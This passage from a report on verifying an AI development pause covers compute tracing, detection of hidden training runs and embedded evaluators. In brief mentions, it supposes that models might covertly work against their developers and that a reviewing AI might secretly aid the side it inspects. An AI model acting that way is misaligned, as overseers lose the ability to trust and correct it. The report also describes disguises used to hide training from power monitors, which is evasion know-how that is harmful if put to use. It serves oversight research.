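| $10^{26}$ | 29,000 | 0.14% | 29 MW |
| $10^{27}$ | 290,000 | 1.4% | 290 MW |

To rule out one 100-day run at $10^{26}$, inspectors would have to account for all but one in 700 of the world's chips. A run spread over a year would need only about 7,900 chips, but it would give inspectors longer to find it. The share of chips they could miss keeps falling as the world's computing capacity grows. Epoch AI finds that the capacity added each quarter doubles every nine months.

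Training GPT-6 Astra took an estimated $9.4\times10^{26}$ operations, which would have required about 270,000 H100s for 100 days, or 1.3% of the stock. A promise not to use more compute than today's largest models is therefore much easier to check than a promise to use far less.

### Following chips from the factory

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, because few companies can make the chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could record each chip at the factory, check it again after packaging and installation, and investigate any that failed to arrive. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*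 adds a global registry, custody records and identity checks on buyers.

Inspectors would then have to make sure the chips stay where they are. The simplest method is to count them and install cameras, which Scher and Thiergart say could start immediately if the owners let inspectors in. New chips could instead report their own location by replying to servers around the world, since the delay in each reply limits how far away the chip can be. This would make most inspection visits unnecessary. But each chip would identify itself with a secret digital key, and anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location.

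The count also needs a common unit, because chips differ in speed. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) converts chips into H100-equivalents by comparing how many 8-bit operations each can do. A Google TPUv7 chip counts as about 2.3 H100s.

Checking is easier because a few companies own most of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of it at the end of 2025. But Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of their compute from cloud companies, so an inspector could not check either developer's promise just by visiting that developer's own buildings. The inspector would also need the cloud companies' records and a way to know that the list of cloud companies was complete.

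Tracing would work best for chips that haven't been sold yet. Koopmanschap and Barten, using Epoch AI's data, match 15.7 million of the 20.2 million existing chips to the companies that own them. The data lists about 1.1 million of the rest as Chinese, and the other 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work would leave around a million chips unaccounted for. A million H100s could carry out about 35 of the $10^{26}$ runs at once. One owner is unlikely to have them all, so the real hidden capacity is probably far smaller, but inspectors couldn't assume that.

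If the world's stock of chips grew 2.5-fold a year and inspectors traced every new chip, today's chips would make up only 40% of the total after one year and 16% after two. However, they could still do as many operations as before until they wore out.

### Looking for undeclared sites

Inspectors would have to search for any untraced chips, and large data centres are fairly easy to find. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a classifier by Joshua Clymer that looks for data centres in satellite images. It found every site above 10 megawatts in its test sample but missed all four smaller ones. Smaller sites are harder to spot because the cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks much like a hospital's, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container.

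Electricity records can help inspectors find AI data centres, which draw power steadily day and night, unlike most offices and shops. Smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power, so inspectors can use the records to list places to visit but can't identify a data centre from them alone. Sales records and building permits can narrow the list. Governments can buy or take satellite images without anyone's permission, but they need utilities' cooperation to get electricity records.

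Epoch AI's *AI data centers* shows how much outsiders can find from public sources. By September 2026, its database, built from satellite images and permits, covered an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute at 86 sites. The version that Koopmanschap and Barten used covered 15%. Most of the remaining 56% is probably not secret, since the project began with the largest sites. But 44% is far below the 99.86% that inspectors would need to account for in the example.

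These methods work less well when someone is trying to hide a site. Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could not then rule out a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although 100,000 would be hard to hide. The 29,000 chips in the example fall within that range. For limits of $10^{25}$ or lower, searching for buildings would add little, and inspectors would have to rely on tracing and on people who knew about the site.

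### Telling training from other work

Most declared chips will be doing permitted work, such as inference (answering customers' questions). Training also adjusts the model's weights, which changes how much power the chip draws, and a sensor outside the chip can record this pattern.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings while the chip ran 17 language models and 25 programs unrelated to AI. Their software distinguished training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy on models that were new to it. The chip also measures its own power use, but the operator controls the software that reports those readings and could forge them.

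Gargiulo and Kulp then disguised training in four ways, which slowed it by 28% to 69%. They tested detection software on each disguise after training the software on the others. It caught three of the disguises at least 99% of the time, but the fourth only 48% to 88% of the time, depending on the model. Adding a rule raised the detection rate for the fourth to at least 98%. They wrote that rule with the fourth disguise in mind, so the result is weaker evidence about disguises that nobody has tried yet.

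*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a monitor that learns only what permitted work looks like on a chip and flags everything else, so it doesn't require anticipating how training might be disguised. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of training that Kimpson had hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

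That approach depends on the recordings of permitted work. If inspectors leave out one kind of permitted work, the monitor keeps raising false alarms, so the problem is obvious. But if the operator corrupts the recordings, the monitor can miss hidden training without any sign of a problem. Testing the monitor on known training exposes only some of these failures, so inspectors would have to supervise the recording closely.

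If the false-alarm rate stayed the same, 10,000 monitored chips would produce about 1,100 false alarms an hour. But inspectors could ignore isolated alarms, because a large training run should set off thousands of monitors at once.

A single meter for a whole building would be much easier to install. During a large training run, thousands of chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results, usually about once a second, and the building's power use rises and falls with them. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated this. Five minutes of readings, at only two a second, were enough for their method to catch at least 96% of undisguised runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

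Most of the disguises tested barely worked. The most effective one hid training in up to 73% of five-minute windows, but a full day of power readings still exposed 87% of the runs that used it. In small experiments, the disguises that worked best required 93% to 267% more compute to reach the same result. In the example, the developer would need between 56,000 and 106,000 chips instead of 29,000, which would make the run harder to hide from people counting chips.

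These results come from simulated data centres, and nobody has yet repeated them with a meter on a real one. The method detects a regular rhythm rather than training itself, so some permitted work could trigger it.

Inspectors could make training impractical instead of trying to detect it. Scher and Thiergart suggest connecting chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The slow links could carry a model's text answers, but not the much larger updates that chips exchange during training. A group of 128 H100s working alone would take about 62 years to do $10^{26}$ operations. Inspectors would need access to the cables but not to the developer's code.

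### Re-running a sample of the work

Power readings show roughly what kind of work a chip did. To find out whether it did the particular work its owner declared, inspectors can repeat some of it. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a system that works roughly as follows:

1. Devices on the network cables copy the data going to and from the chips and calculate a short digital fingerprint of each record. Changing the record afterwards would change the fingerprint.
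2. The developer keeps the records, and the inspector receives only the fingerprints.
3. The inspector later picks some records at random, and the developer loads them into an isolated set of computers.
4. Those computers check each record against its fingerprint, repeat the calculation and report only whether the result matches.

A fairly small sample is enough. If a fraction $f$ of the records are false, the chance that a random sample of $n$ records includes at least one of them is

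$$1-(1-f)^n.$$

If 1% of a data centre's records are false, an inspector who checks 300 at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one false record. If 0.1% are false, the inspector needs to check about 3,000 for the same chance. These sample sizes are the same whether the data centre produces a million records a day or a billion.

Repeating a calculation exactly is hard because computers round numbers as they add them. Chips that add the same numbers in a different order can get slightly different results, and a language model may then produce a different word. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a May meeting of over 100 researchers and engineers, describes a prototype by Roy Rinberg of Harvard that overcomes these problems. A developer could instead supply a zero-knowledge proof, which proves mathematically that it did a calculation correctly without revealing anything else about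 the calculation. Producing these proofs has historically taken many orders of magnitude more computing than the calculation itself, though researchers have narrowed the gap in the last two years.

Sampling can expose false records but not unrecorded work, so inspectors also need what Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting. The developer lists everything its chips did, the inspectors confirm the list, and together they work out whether enough chip time is unaccounted for to allow a forbidden run.

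Suppose a data centre has 10,000 H100s and inspectors can account for 95% of their time over 30 days. The other 5% is 360,000 chip-hours, enough for about $5\times10^{23}$ operations. At that rate, a training run of $10^{26}$ operations would take 16 years, so the data centre would pass inspection. But the world has enough chips for about 2,000 data centres of this size. If 5% of the time at all of them were unexplained, the total would be enough for ten such runs a month. One developer could not use all that time, but a large cloud company or a government might control a good part of it.

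*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes another approach, which is to record all traffic on the link between a data centre and the outside world. An operator might still do secret work inside, but the recording is meant to make it infeasible to send the results out through that link unnoticed.

### Six layers of checks

Baker and colleagues combine these methods with others that depend on people. They describe six layers and think any one of them, if complete, could verify compliance by itself.

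| Layer | What it can show | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | What code and models a chip ran | Very secure chips, and possibly replacements for existing ones | Someone has to trust the manufacturer |
| Network taps | Whether data passing between chips fits the declared work | Devices that both sides have vetted, and trusted computers to analyse the data | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chips |
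| Power meters and other physical sensors | Whether the chips did more work than the operator declared | Sensors, tamper-proof enclosures and trusted computers for re-running work | Readings are coarse and nobody has solved all the technical problems |
| Whistleblower programmes | Breaches that staff know about | Protection and rewards for staff | Accomplices may be few and loyal |
| Interviews | Contradictions between people's accounts | Access to staff | People may lie successfully |
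| National intelligence | Hidden sites, purchases and projects | Capable intelligence agencies | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

Chip features could give the most exact record, but they are only as trustworthy as the chip itself. Taps and power meters can monitor chips that lack good security, and inspectors can add some types to existing data centres. Taps record the data that chips exchange, and power readings can reveal work that the operator left out of its records. These devices don't help at sites where nobody has installed them, so finding hidden sites depends more on chip tracing, intelligence and staff who are willing to talk.

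How much several layers help depends on whether they fail for different reasons. If three layers each have a 50% chance of missing a violation and fail independently, all three will miss it one time in eight. If they always fail together, they will miss it half the time, which is no better than one layer. For example, one corrupt guard might be able to disable a meter, a tap and a camera. Baker and colleagues call their layers "largely independent", but only testing them against people who are trying to cheat can show whether that is true.

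### What could start today

Scher and Thiergart think countries could probably verify many agreements even if they had to do so very soon. Harack and colleagues say nobody could verify rules on data-centre computing today, but that five years of serious effort would probably make it possible.

They disagree less than it seems. Scher and Thiergart also write that the vast majority of their methods need years of research. Their optimism depends on inspectors having access to data centres, because people who can walk through the buildings, count chips and watch the cables can replace much of the missing technology. Harack and colleagues assume that governments will refuse much of that access because armies and intelligence agencies will be doing secret work on the same kinds of chips. They also assume that developers will be able to train models across many data centres with little loss of efficiency,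 and that algorithms may improve rapidly.

A company that sells chatbots has trade secrets but no military secrets, so it could accept inspectors sooner than a government could. This is a good reason to try these methods first on companies' voluntary commitments. Baker and colleagues agree that methods based on staff could provide some assurance with little preparation, but they warn that people will probably be able to get around the technical layers until much more research is done.

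How hard a promise is to check also depends on what the developer promises. Koopmanschap and Barten note that when inspectors can't establish what chips are doing, they can have the chips switched off and verify that they stay off. A developer that shut down a whole cluster could therefore prove it today with an inspector and a power meter. It is much harder to prove that a cluster is only serving customers, but companies would want to keep serving customers during a pause because it brings in revenue.

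### The test beds of 2026

Engineers have begun to build parts of these systems. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, describes a pilot in which the firm is combining network taps with re-running on a rack of H200s. Amodo is also working on power analysis and on ways to prove that a computer's memory has been wiped.

*Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, by the start-up Lucid Computing, describes an 18-month project at a government-funded research institute to test whether such systems survive attack. Lucid is adding monitoring equipment to two servers, with eight H100s each, that also do the institute's ordinary work. The equipment should let outsiders check where the chips are, whether they did the declared jobs and which model they loaded. An independent team at the institute will then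 try to defeat it. Lucid builds and repairs the system but cannot review the attack plan in advance. The two sides agree on rules for publishing the results, including failures, before testing starts.

This is a better test than a demonstration by the system's own designers. To pass, the equipment must detect when chips are moved without authorisation and when network traffic exceeds the approved limits. It must also estimate the amount of computing from power use to within 10%, and Lucid must fix every serious security flaw that the tests reveal. Lucid does not seem to have published results by early December 2026.

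A 10% error would be good for a first system but far too large for a frontier data centre. Epoch AI estimates that the largest site already had the equivalent of 300,000 H100s in June 2025. A 10% error there would amount to the equivalent of 30,000 H100s, enough for the forbidden run in the example, so inspectors would have to combine the power estimate with re-running or another check.

Lucid also admits that nobody knows how to scale the system from two servers to 100,000 chips, and that the system can do nothing about chips the owner hasn't declared. It cites an assessment by Amodo that researchers have made significant progress on the algorithms for re-running work, but that physical audits, the installation of taps and the security of the computers that would re-run the work are "not on track". When Lucid described the project, nobody had started testing re-running systems for weaknesses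 by attacking them. Lucid offers researchers free use of a test site in Sunnyvale, California, if they agree to publish what they find.

### Old chips, trade secrets and false alarms

Even if the test beds succeed, millions of chips already in use lack the security features that the strongest checks require. Their owners won't want to replace them all, so Cankaya's design uses equipment that inspectors can add to existing data centres. He wants this equipment to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. That could still be a very large sum for a company with hundreds of thousands of chips.

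Splitting training across several sites weakens most of the checks at once. Small sites are harder to find, and each one's share of the work may look harmless alone. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that software for recognising training becomes less accurate when a developer spreads the work over several cloud providers. Inspectors would then have to compare records from companies that are often competitors.

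The difference between training and permitted work is also becoming less clear. During reinforcement learning, a model produces answers much of the time, just as it does for customers, and its weights are updated only some of the time. If a company is allowed to make small adjustments to an old model, an inspector would also have to decide when those adjustments add up to a new model, and couldn't decide that from power readings.

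Developers will worry that inspections could expose their model weights, methods and customers' data. Power readings are fairly safe because they reveal little. Re-running reveals more, so Cankaya would keep the records inside the monitored building and let the inspector see only an answer in an agreed format. Baker and colleagues also warn that whoever runs a checking system could abuse it to gain information or power, so they would limit checks to very large amounts of compute.

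Each side also needs to trust the devices doing the checking. The AViD report notes that modern chips can already give evidence of which software they are running, but users have to trust the manufacturer, and the protection is weak against an expert with physical access. Rival governments are unlikely to accept each other's chips on those terms. In Cankaya's system, each side would use simple devices from its own suppliers, and the two sides would compare results. The fingerprinting proposal also avoids the need for a processor that both sides trust. It uses passive splitters to copy the light in a fibre-optic cable. The proposal estimates that a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

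Finally, inspectors will sometimes find a mismatch and not know what caused it. A fingerprint might fail to match because someone cheated, because the software had a bug or because a cosmic ray flipped a bit in memory. If inspectors treat every mismatch as a breach, an honest developer could lose the agreement over a faulty cable, but if they accept every explanation, a dishonest developer can always explain away its cheating. Cankaya therefore wants both sides to run the system long enough to learn its usual errors before they rely on it, and to agree in advance on how much more the developer must disclose each time an explanation fails.

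## How could outsiders check research, staff and secret projects?

A developer could shut down every large training run and still get closer to building advanced AI. Its researchers could look for better algorithms, test them on a few chips and save them until the pause ends. If algorithms improve threefold in a year, a year of this work would help as much as tripling the developer's chips.

The experiments can be very small. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites an analysis by Barnett of the new algorithms behind the language models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers developed about half of these algorithms with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips, or around $10^{21}$ operations. Eight H100s could do that much work in about four days while drawing 8 kilowatts. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of this size.

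But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in larger models, and some of the most important ones help much more at large scale. A team working in secret might end the pause with a list of promising methods without knowing which ones work at scale. To find out before the pause ended, it would need a bigger cluster, which is easier to detect.

Research also needs people, and few have the skills to advance frontier AI. Scher thinks there are probably tens of thousands, though estimates range from thousands, counting only technical staff at frontier companies, to tens of millions, counting every software engineer. Many ways to check research involve watching these people or encouraging them to talk.

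### Which research would be off limits

The draft treaty that Scher works from divides "restricted research" into controlled research, which is allowed but monitored by inspectors, and banned research, which is mostly work likely to make frontier models more capable. The ban might also cover chip design and ways of training one model across many small sites, since these would help cheaters avoid inspectors. Under these rules, OpenAI and Anthropic could keep serving their existing models but would have to stop their frontier research.

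Scher leaves open exactly where the ban should begin, and the boundary will be difficult to draw. An engineer who makes an old model cheaper to run for customers may also make it cheaper to train a new one, because reinforcement learning also involves producing answers. If a company had promised to stop "capabilities research", it and a rival could honestly disagree about whether this work broke the promise.

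Requiring researchers to register their plans in advance would help. Inspectors could then rule on unclear cases before the work began, and anyone who did banned research without registering it would find it hard to claim they had misunderstood the rules.

### The 28 mechanisms

Scher lists 28 ways to make sure that nobody is doing banned research, in four groups.

| Purpose | Number | Examples | Most promising |
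|---|---|---|---|
| Find covert projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, interviews, search warrants, sting operations | Whistleblowers and intelligence gathering |
| Monitor declared organisations | 12 | Resident auditors, software on staff computers, advance registration of research | Automated code review |
| Check what declared chips are doing | 5 | Reviewing training code, screening what models read and write | Screening models' work, and looking for new methods in training runs |
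| Stop tools and knowledge from spreading | 3 | Protecting model weights and algorithms | None singled out |

The ranking is Scher's informal judgement of costs and benefits. Five of the 28 aren't verification in the usual sense. For example, national leaders could publicly order officials to report any secret AI project, even one a superior had approved. In 1973, the director of the CIA gave a similar order about illegitimate activities.

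Looking for new methods in training runs is a good way around the problem of tiny experiments. A secret team with a small cluster would eventually want to use its discoveries on a large one, which inspectors are much more likely to be watching. Inspectors could compare the training code, by hand or with software, with methods known before the ban. This wouldn't catch a team with its own large secret data centre.

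A company pausing alone could use the same idea. It could give evaluators a digital fingerprint of its code on the first day of the pause, and they could look for unexplained improvements when it restarted. They couldn't prove when someone had thought of an idea, but they would have reason to suspect that research had continued if the company restarted with a dozen new methods that already worked well.

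### Whistleblowers and interviews

A whistleblower can expose a project that inspectors had no reason to suspect. If each of the $n$ people who know about a project has an independent chance $q$ of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one reports it is $1-(1-q)^n$, the same formula as for random checks of records. If $q$ is 0.5%, a project with 1,000 people has a 99% chance of exposure within a year, and one with 50 people has a 22% chance. The real figure for the small project is probably lower, because its leaders can choose people they trust.

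Rewards could raise $q$. Scher points to the US Securities and Exchange Commission as a model. It gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. But California's SB 53 caps a fine at $1 million, and the same percentages of the maximum fine would give an employee $100,000 to $300,000, possibly less than the value of the company shares they would be risking. Someone exposing a state project would need protection more than money, and Scher suggests offering asylum to the whistleblower and their family.

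Baker and colleagues want whistleblowing programmes to be narrow and non-public, so that staff can report a breach to inspectors without publicly revealing how to build the model. This would also let inspectors check a report before it damaged an innocent company.

Inspectors could also ask researchers who haven't come forward what they have worked on since the ban began, and look for contradictions between their accounts. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to interview staff at the facilities they visit. Scher suggests that a researcher's own government could oversee the interview to prevent mistreatment, but this would be a problem if that government were running the secret project.

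A lie detector would add little by itself. Suppose 20 out of 10,000 researchers work on a secret project, and a test flags 80% of liars and 10% of honest people. It would flag 16 of the 20, along with 998 honest people. Scher thinks even a weak signal could be a reason to investigate further, but in this case inspectors would have to investigate about a thousand people.

### Reading the code and tracking the staff

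At companies known to be capable of banned research, Scher would have an AI read all the code, along with experiment logs and research documents. The AI might report that a program contains a new training algorithm without showing the program to a human inspector. Companies already use AI tools to look for bugs in code, so part of the technology exists.

The reviewing AI has to be good at spotting banned research and hard to fool, and inspectors have to be sure that it isn't helping the other side. They also need to know that it has seen everything, and the same goes for filters that check requests to AI models for banned research. Companies already run similar filters to prevent misuse, but a filter works only where the company has switched it on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month gap, ending in April 2026,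 in which Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not cover its human feedback platforms. About 50,000 people had access to those platforms. The public knows about the gap because Anthropic disclosed it.

Tracking staff would make it harder to work around the review. Inspectors could oversee monitoring software on researchers' work computers and check door records and network activity, as some employers do to catch people with a second job. In a stricter version, researchers would work in secure rooms without their own phones or laptops. Inspectors still couldn't stop someone from thinking about algorithms at home. Intelligence agencies could also watch hiring and chip rentals. Several pretraining experts leaving for the same unknown employer would be worth investigating.

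Scher also suggests a cheaper measure, which is to have at least five employees from different divisions regularly sign a statement that nobody is doing or planning banned research. American chief executives already certify their companies' accounts and can face criminal penalties for lying. A developer determined to cheat could find five people to sign, but each signer would have a personal reason to worry about an investigation.

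Scher would also station full-time auditors inside the companies. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at every US nuclear power plant since 1978. Frontier AI companies began to accept something similar in 2026, although they chose the inspectors themselves.

### Who is inside the companies now

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why evaluators want to work inside AI developers. Until recently, they usually tested a model's final version shortly before release, which was too late to catch problems that arose earlier in development, such as the attack on Hugging Face. Testing released models is even less useful for checking a promise not to build something. In its risk report, Anthropic disclosed an internal model that it has no plans to release, and outside testers could not have discovered this model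 by testing the company's products.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have company equipment, office space and access to internal tools. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, but Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) confirms that the company can't veto what the evaluators publish.

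OpenAI had promised the same level of access in September. On 16 November it named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, but Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that their terms fall well short of the promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) likewise describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Transluce, one of the assessors, also says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

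| Evaluator | Company | Work | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Assess risks, with employee-like access | Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| METR | OpenAI | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The first phase covers only that run |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Spend four months checking whether models covertly work against their developers | It can't freely publish what employees say |
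| Transluce | OpenAI | Spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests | It can't publish results on models that only OpenAI uses |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Study the inner workings of models during training | Its assessments are mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

These terms may be reasonable for studying how models behave, but some would be poorly suited to checking a pause. If OpenAI built a model it had promised not to build, it would probably use the model only internally, at least at first, and Transluce couldn't publish its results on such a model. Transluce would still give its complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody outside the company's management would know.

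Apollo has a similar problem with interviews. If an engineer told Apollo about a forbidden training run, Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently. Apollo may, however, disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits essential, and for a pause it could be the most important term in the contract. A refusal wouldn't prove a breach, but rivals would want to know why OpenAI had refused.

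### What METR learned at Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic show how much inside access matters. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. METR had seen some non-public material and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". It thought the evidence in Anthropic's report was inadequate, and agreed with the conclusion only because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release.

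METR's next review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), relied only on the private version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but didn't, and it redacted nothing. METR again agreed that the risk was low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version gave METR a worse impression of the company's monitoring than the public evidence would have.

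The most useful discovery was that Anthropic was less sure in private than in public that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. In August, the company told the public that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

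Outsiders need this kind of information. If Anthropic had been obliged to stop on crossing the threshold, the public version would have suggested that the company had not yet crossed it, while the private version showed that it might have.

METR also made its own estimate in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They took no payment, although Anthropic let them use its models for free.

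METR estimated a roughly twofold speed-up, but would not have been surprised if the true figure had been 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the speed-up was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe the important evidence that was missing. Readers therefore have to trust METR's interpretation of the redacted evidence. METR admits that much of it had more than one plausible interpretation, and even researchers inside Anthropic weren't sure what it meant.

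Some of this uncertainty is inherent in the question, because nobody can observe how fast the research would have gone without AI. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) thinks talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because companies make few claims about risk that anyone could clearly prove or disprove. A promise not to start a particular training run is much more clear-cut, so evaluators with the same access should be able to check it with more confidence.

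### Could evaluators certify that a company has stopped?

METR could probably confirm that Anthropic has delayed its next pretraining run until January. To certify that the company had stopped frontier development altogether, evaluators would need to see all its code and a complete list of its computing. They could check that list against contracts and payments to cloud companies. They would also need to be free to speak privately with any employee and to publish what they learned without the company's approval.

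The arrangement also has to keep working during a dispute. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR has too few staff, is too close to the industry, and has authority that Anthropic can revoke. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* discusses how METR's need for good relations with companies affected the way it handled redactions and unflattering claims.

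Gyges is right that an evaluator who can be thrown out isn't like a bank regulator, but outsiders would at least notice the expulsion. METR could help them notice sooner by publishing a short weekly statement that the run hadn't started. If Anthropic then revoked METR's access, the statements would stop, and rivals would know within days.

Funding outside evaluation is a harder problem. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says the company expects that it and Accenture will each invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. It concedes that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation and no standard for what embedded evaluators should see. An industry levy paid to a separate body would fund evaluators without making them depend on the company they are judging.

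METR has also had more practice with companies that want to cooperate. A company that had secretly broken its promise to stop would try to game an outside review. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which used internal documents, written answers and interviews with staff, warned that METR's practices at the time would not hold up against a developer that did this.

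The simplest way to fool embedded evaluators is to do the work somewhere else. Suppose outsiders think there is a 10% chance that a company is cheating, and evaluators have a 90% chance of catching any cheating done inside it. If a cheating company would always do the work inside, a clean report should reduce the 10% to about 1%. If there is a 70% chance that it would do the work elsewhere, where the evaluators see nothing, the report should reduce the 10% only to 7.5%.

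To rule out work by a partner, evaluators would have to follow the company's money, staff and model weights. They would need to know who had received a copy of the weights, whether the company had licensed its methods, and where its former researchers had gone. The partner would have to give them access too, so the company would need to require this in its contracts before the pause began.

A company can't open a state programme to inspection. The government could classify the work and forbid the company's staff to mention it, and an evaluator without security clearance couldn't enter the building. Other countries would have to rely on intelligence, defectors or treaty inspectors. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows short-notice inspections at any facility in any member state, and the state can't refuse, but no country has ever requested one.

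### The price of watching research

Scher guesses that making frontier research a crime would reduce it to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, because most people obey the law and investors would leave. If progress were proportional to effort, a year of the remaining research would achieve as much as four days to five weeks of research does today. Inspectors would have far less to find, but the ban would burden tens of thousands of people, nearly all of them innocent.

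Scher warns that a government could use the same powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate science. Software that searches a researcher's messages for banned algorithms can just as easily search them for criticism of the government. Whistleblower programmes carry much less of this risk than device monitoring, which is another reason to start with them. Automated review can also limit the intrusion if people see only the files that software has flagged.

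Computer scientists often share code and papers as they work, but one of Scher's proposals would require those in high-risk areas to submit their results for approval first. American law already treats information about nuclear weapons design as classified from the moment someone thinks of it. Classifying algorithms this way could slow a secret project, but it would also slow safety research and make outsiders more dependent on inspectors. While researchers publish freely, anyone can see roughly how far the field has got, and a rule-breaker who believes in open science may publish evidence of the violation.

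AI could make most of this surveillance less useful by reducing the number of people a project needs. Scher wants to prevent developers from building models that can do AI research, perhaps by limiting code to 5% of the training data. METR's findings suggest that it is too late for that at Anthropic, where AI already seems to cause most of the acceleration. A secret project could instead steal or copy an existing model's weights and run the model on unmonitored chips. If ten people could manage such a project, and each had the same 0.5% chance of reporting it within a year, the chance of exposure in that year would be only 5%.

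AI systems that do research are easier to inspect than human researchers in one way, because reading everything an AI writes raises fewer legal and moral objections than reading everything a person writes. But inspectors can monitor only the AIs running on chips they know about, and running a model takes far fewer chips than training one, so it is easier to hide.

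## What do earlier renunciations of weapons and research show?

Scientists and governments have promised before not to build something dangerous. Five of these promises had very different outcomes, depending largely on who could check compliance and what the promiser could gain by cheating.

| Case | What they gave up | Who checked | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA moratorium, 1974–75 | Some genetic engineering experiments | Nobody, formally | Yes, until rules replaced it |
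| Biological Weapons Convention, since 1972 | Biological weapons | Nobody | The Soviet Union broke it from the start |
| South Africa, from 1990 | Six nuclear weapons and part of a seventh | International inspectors with full access | Yes |
| Iraq, 1991–2003 | Nuclear, biological and chemical weapons | UN inspectors whom Iraq often obstructed | Iraq no longer had the weapons, but the US didn't believe it |
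| Mirror life, since 2024 | Creating mirror-image organisms | Nobody, though some funders refuse to pay for it | So far |

### A pause that scientists kept

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria. Some of them feared that this recombinant DNA could make a common bacterium dangerous. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1974), Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked researchers everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One kind could give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. The pause was to last until an international conference could assess the danger.

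Many scientists protested the moratorium on recombinant DNA research. But according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, the moratorium, the first voluntary one in the history of science, "was universally observed".

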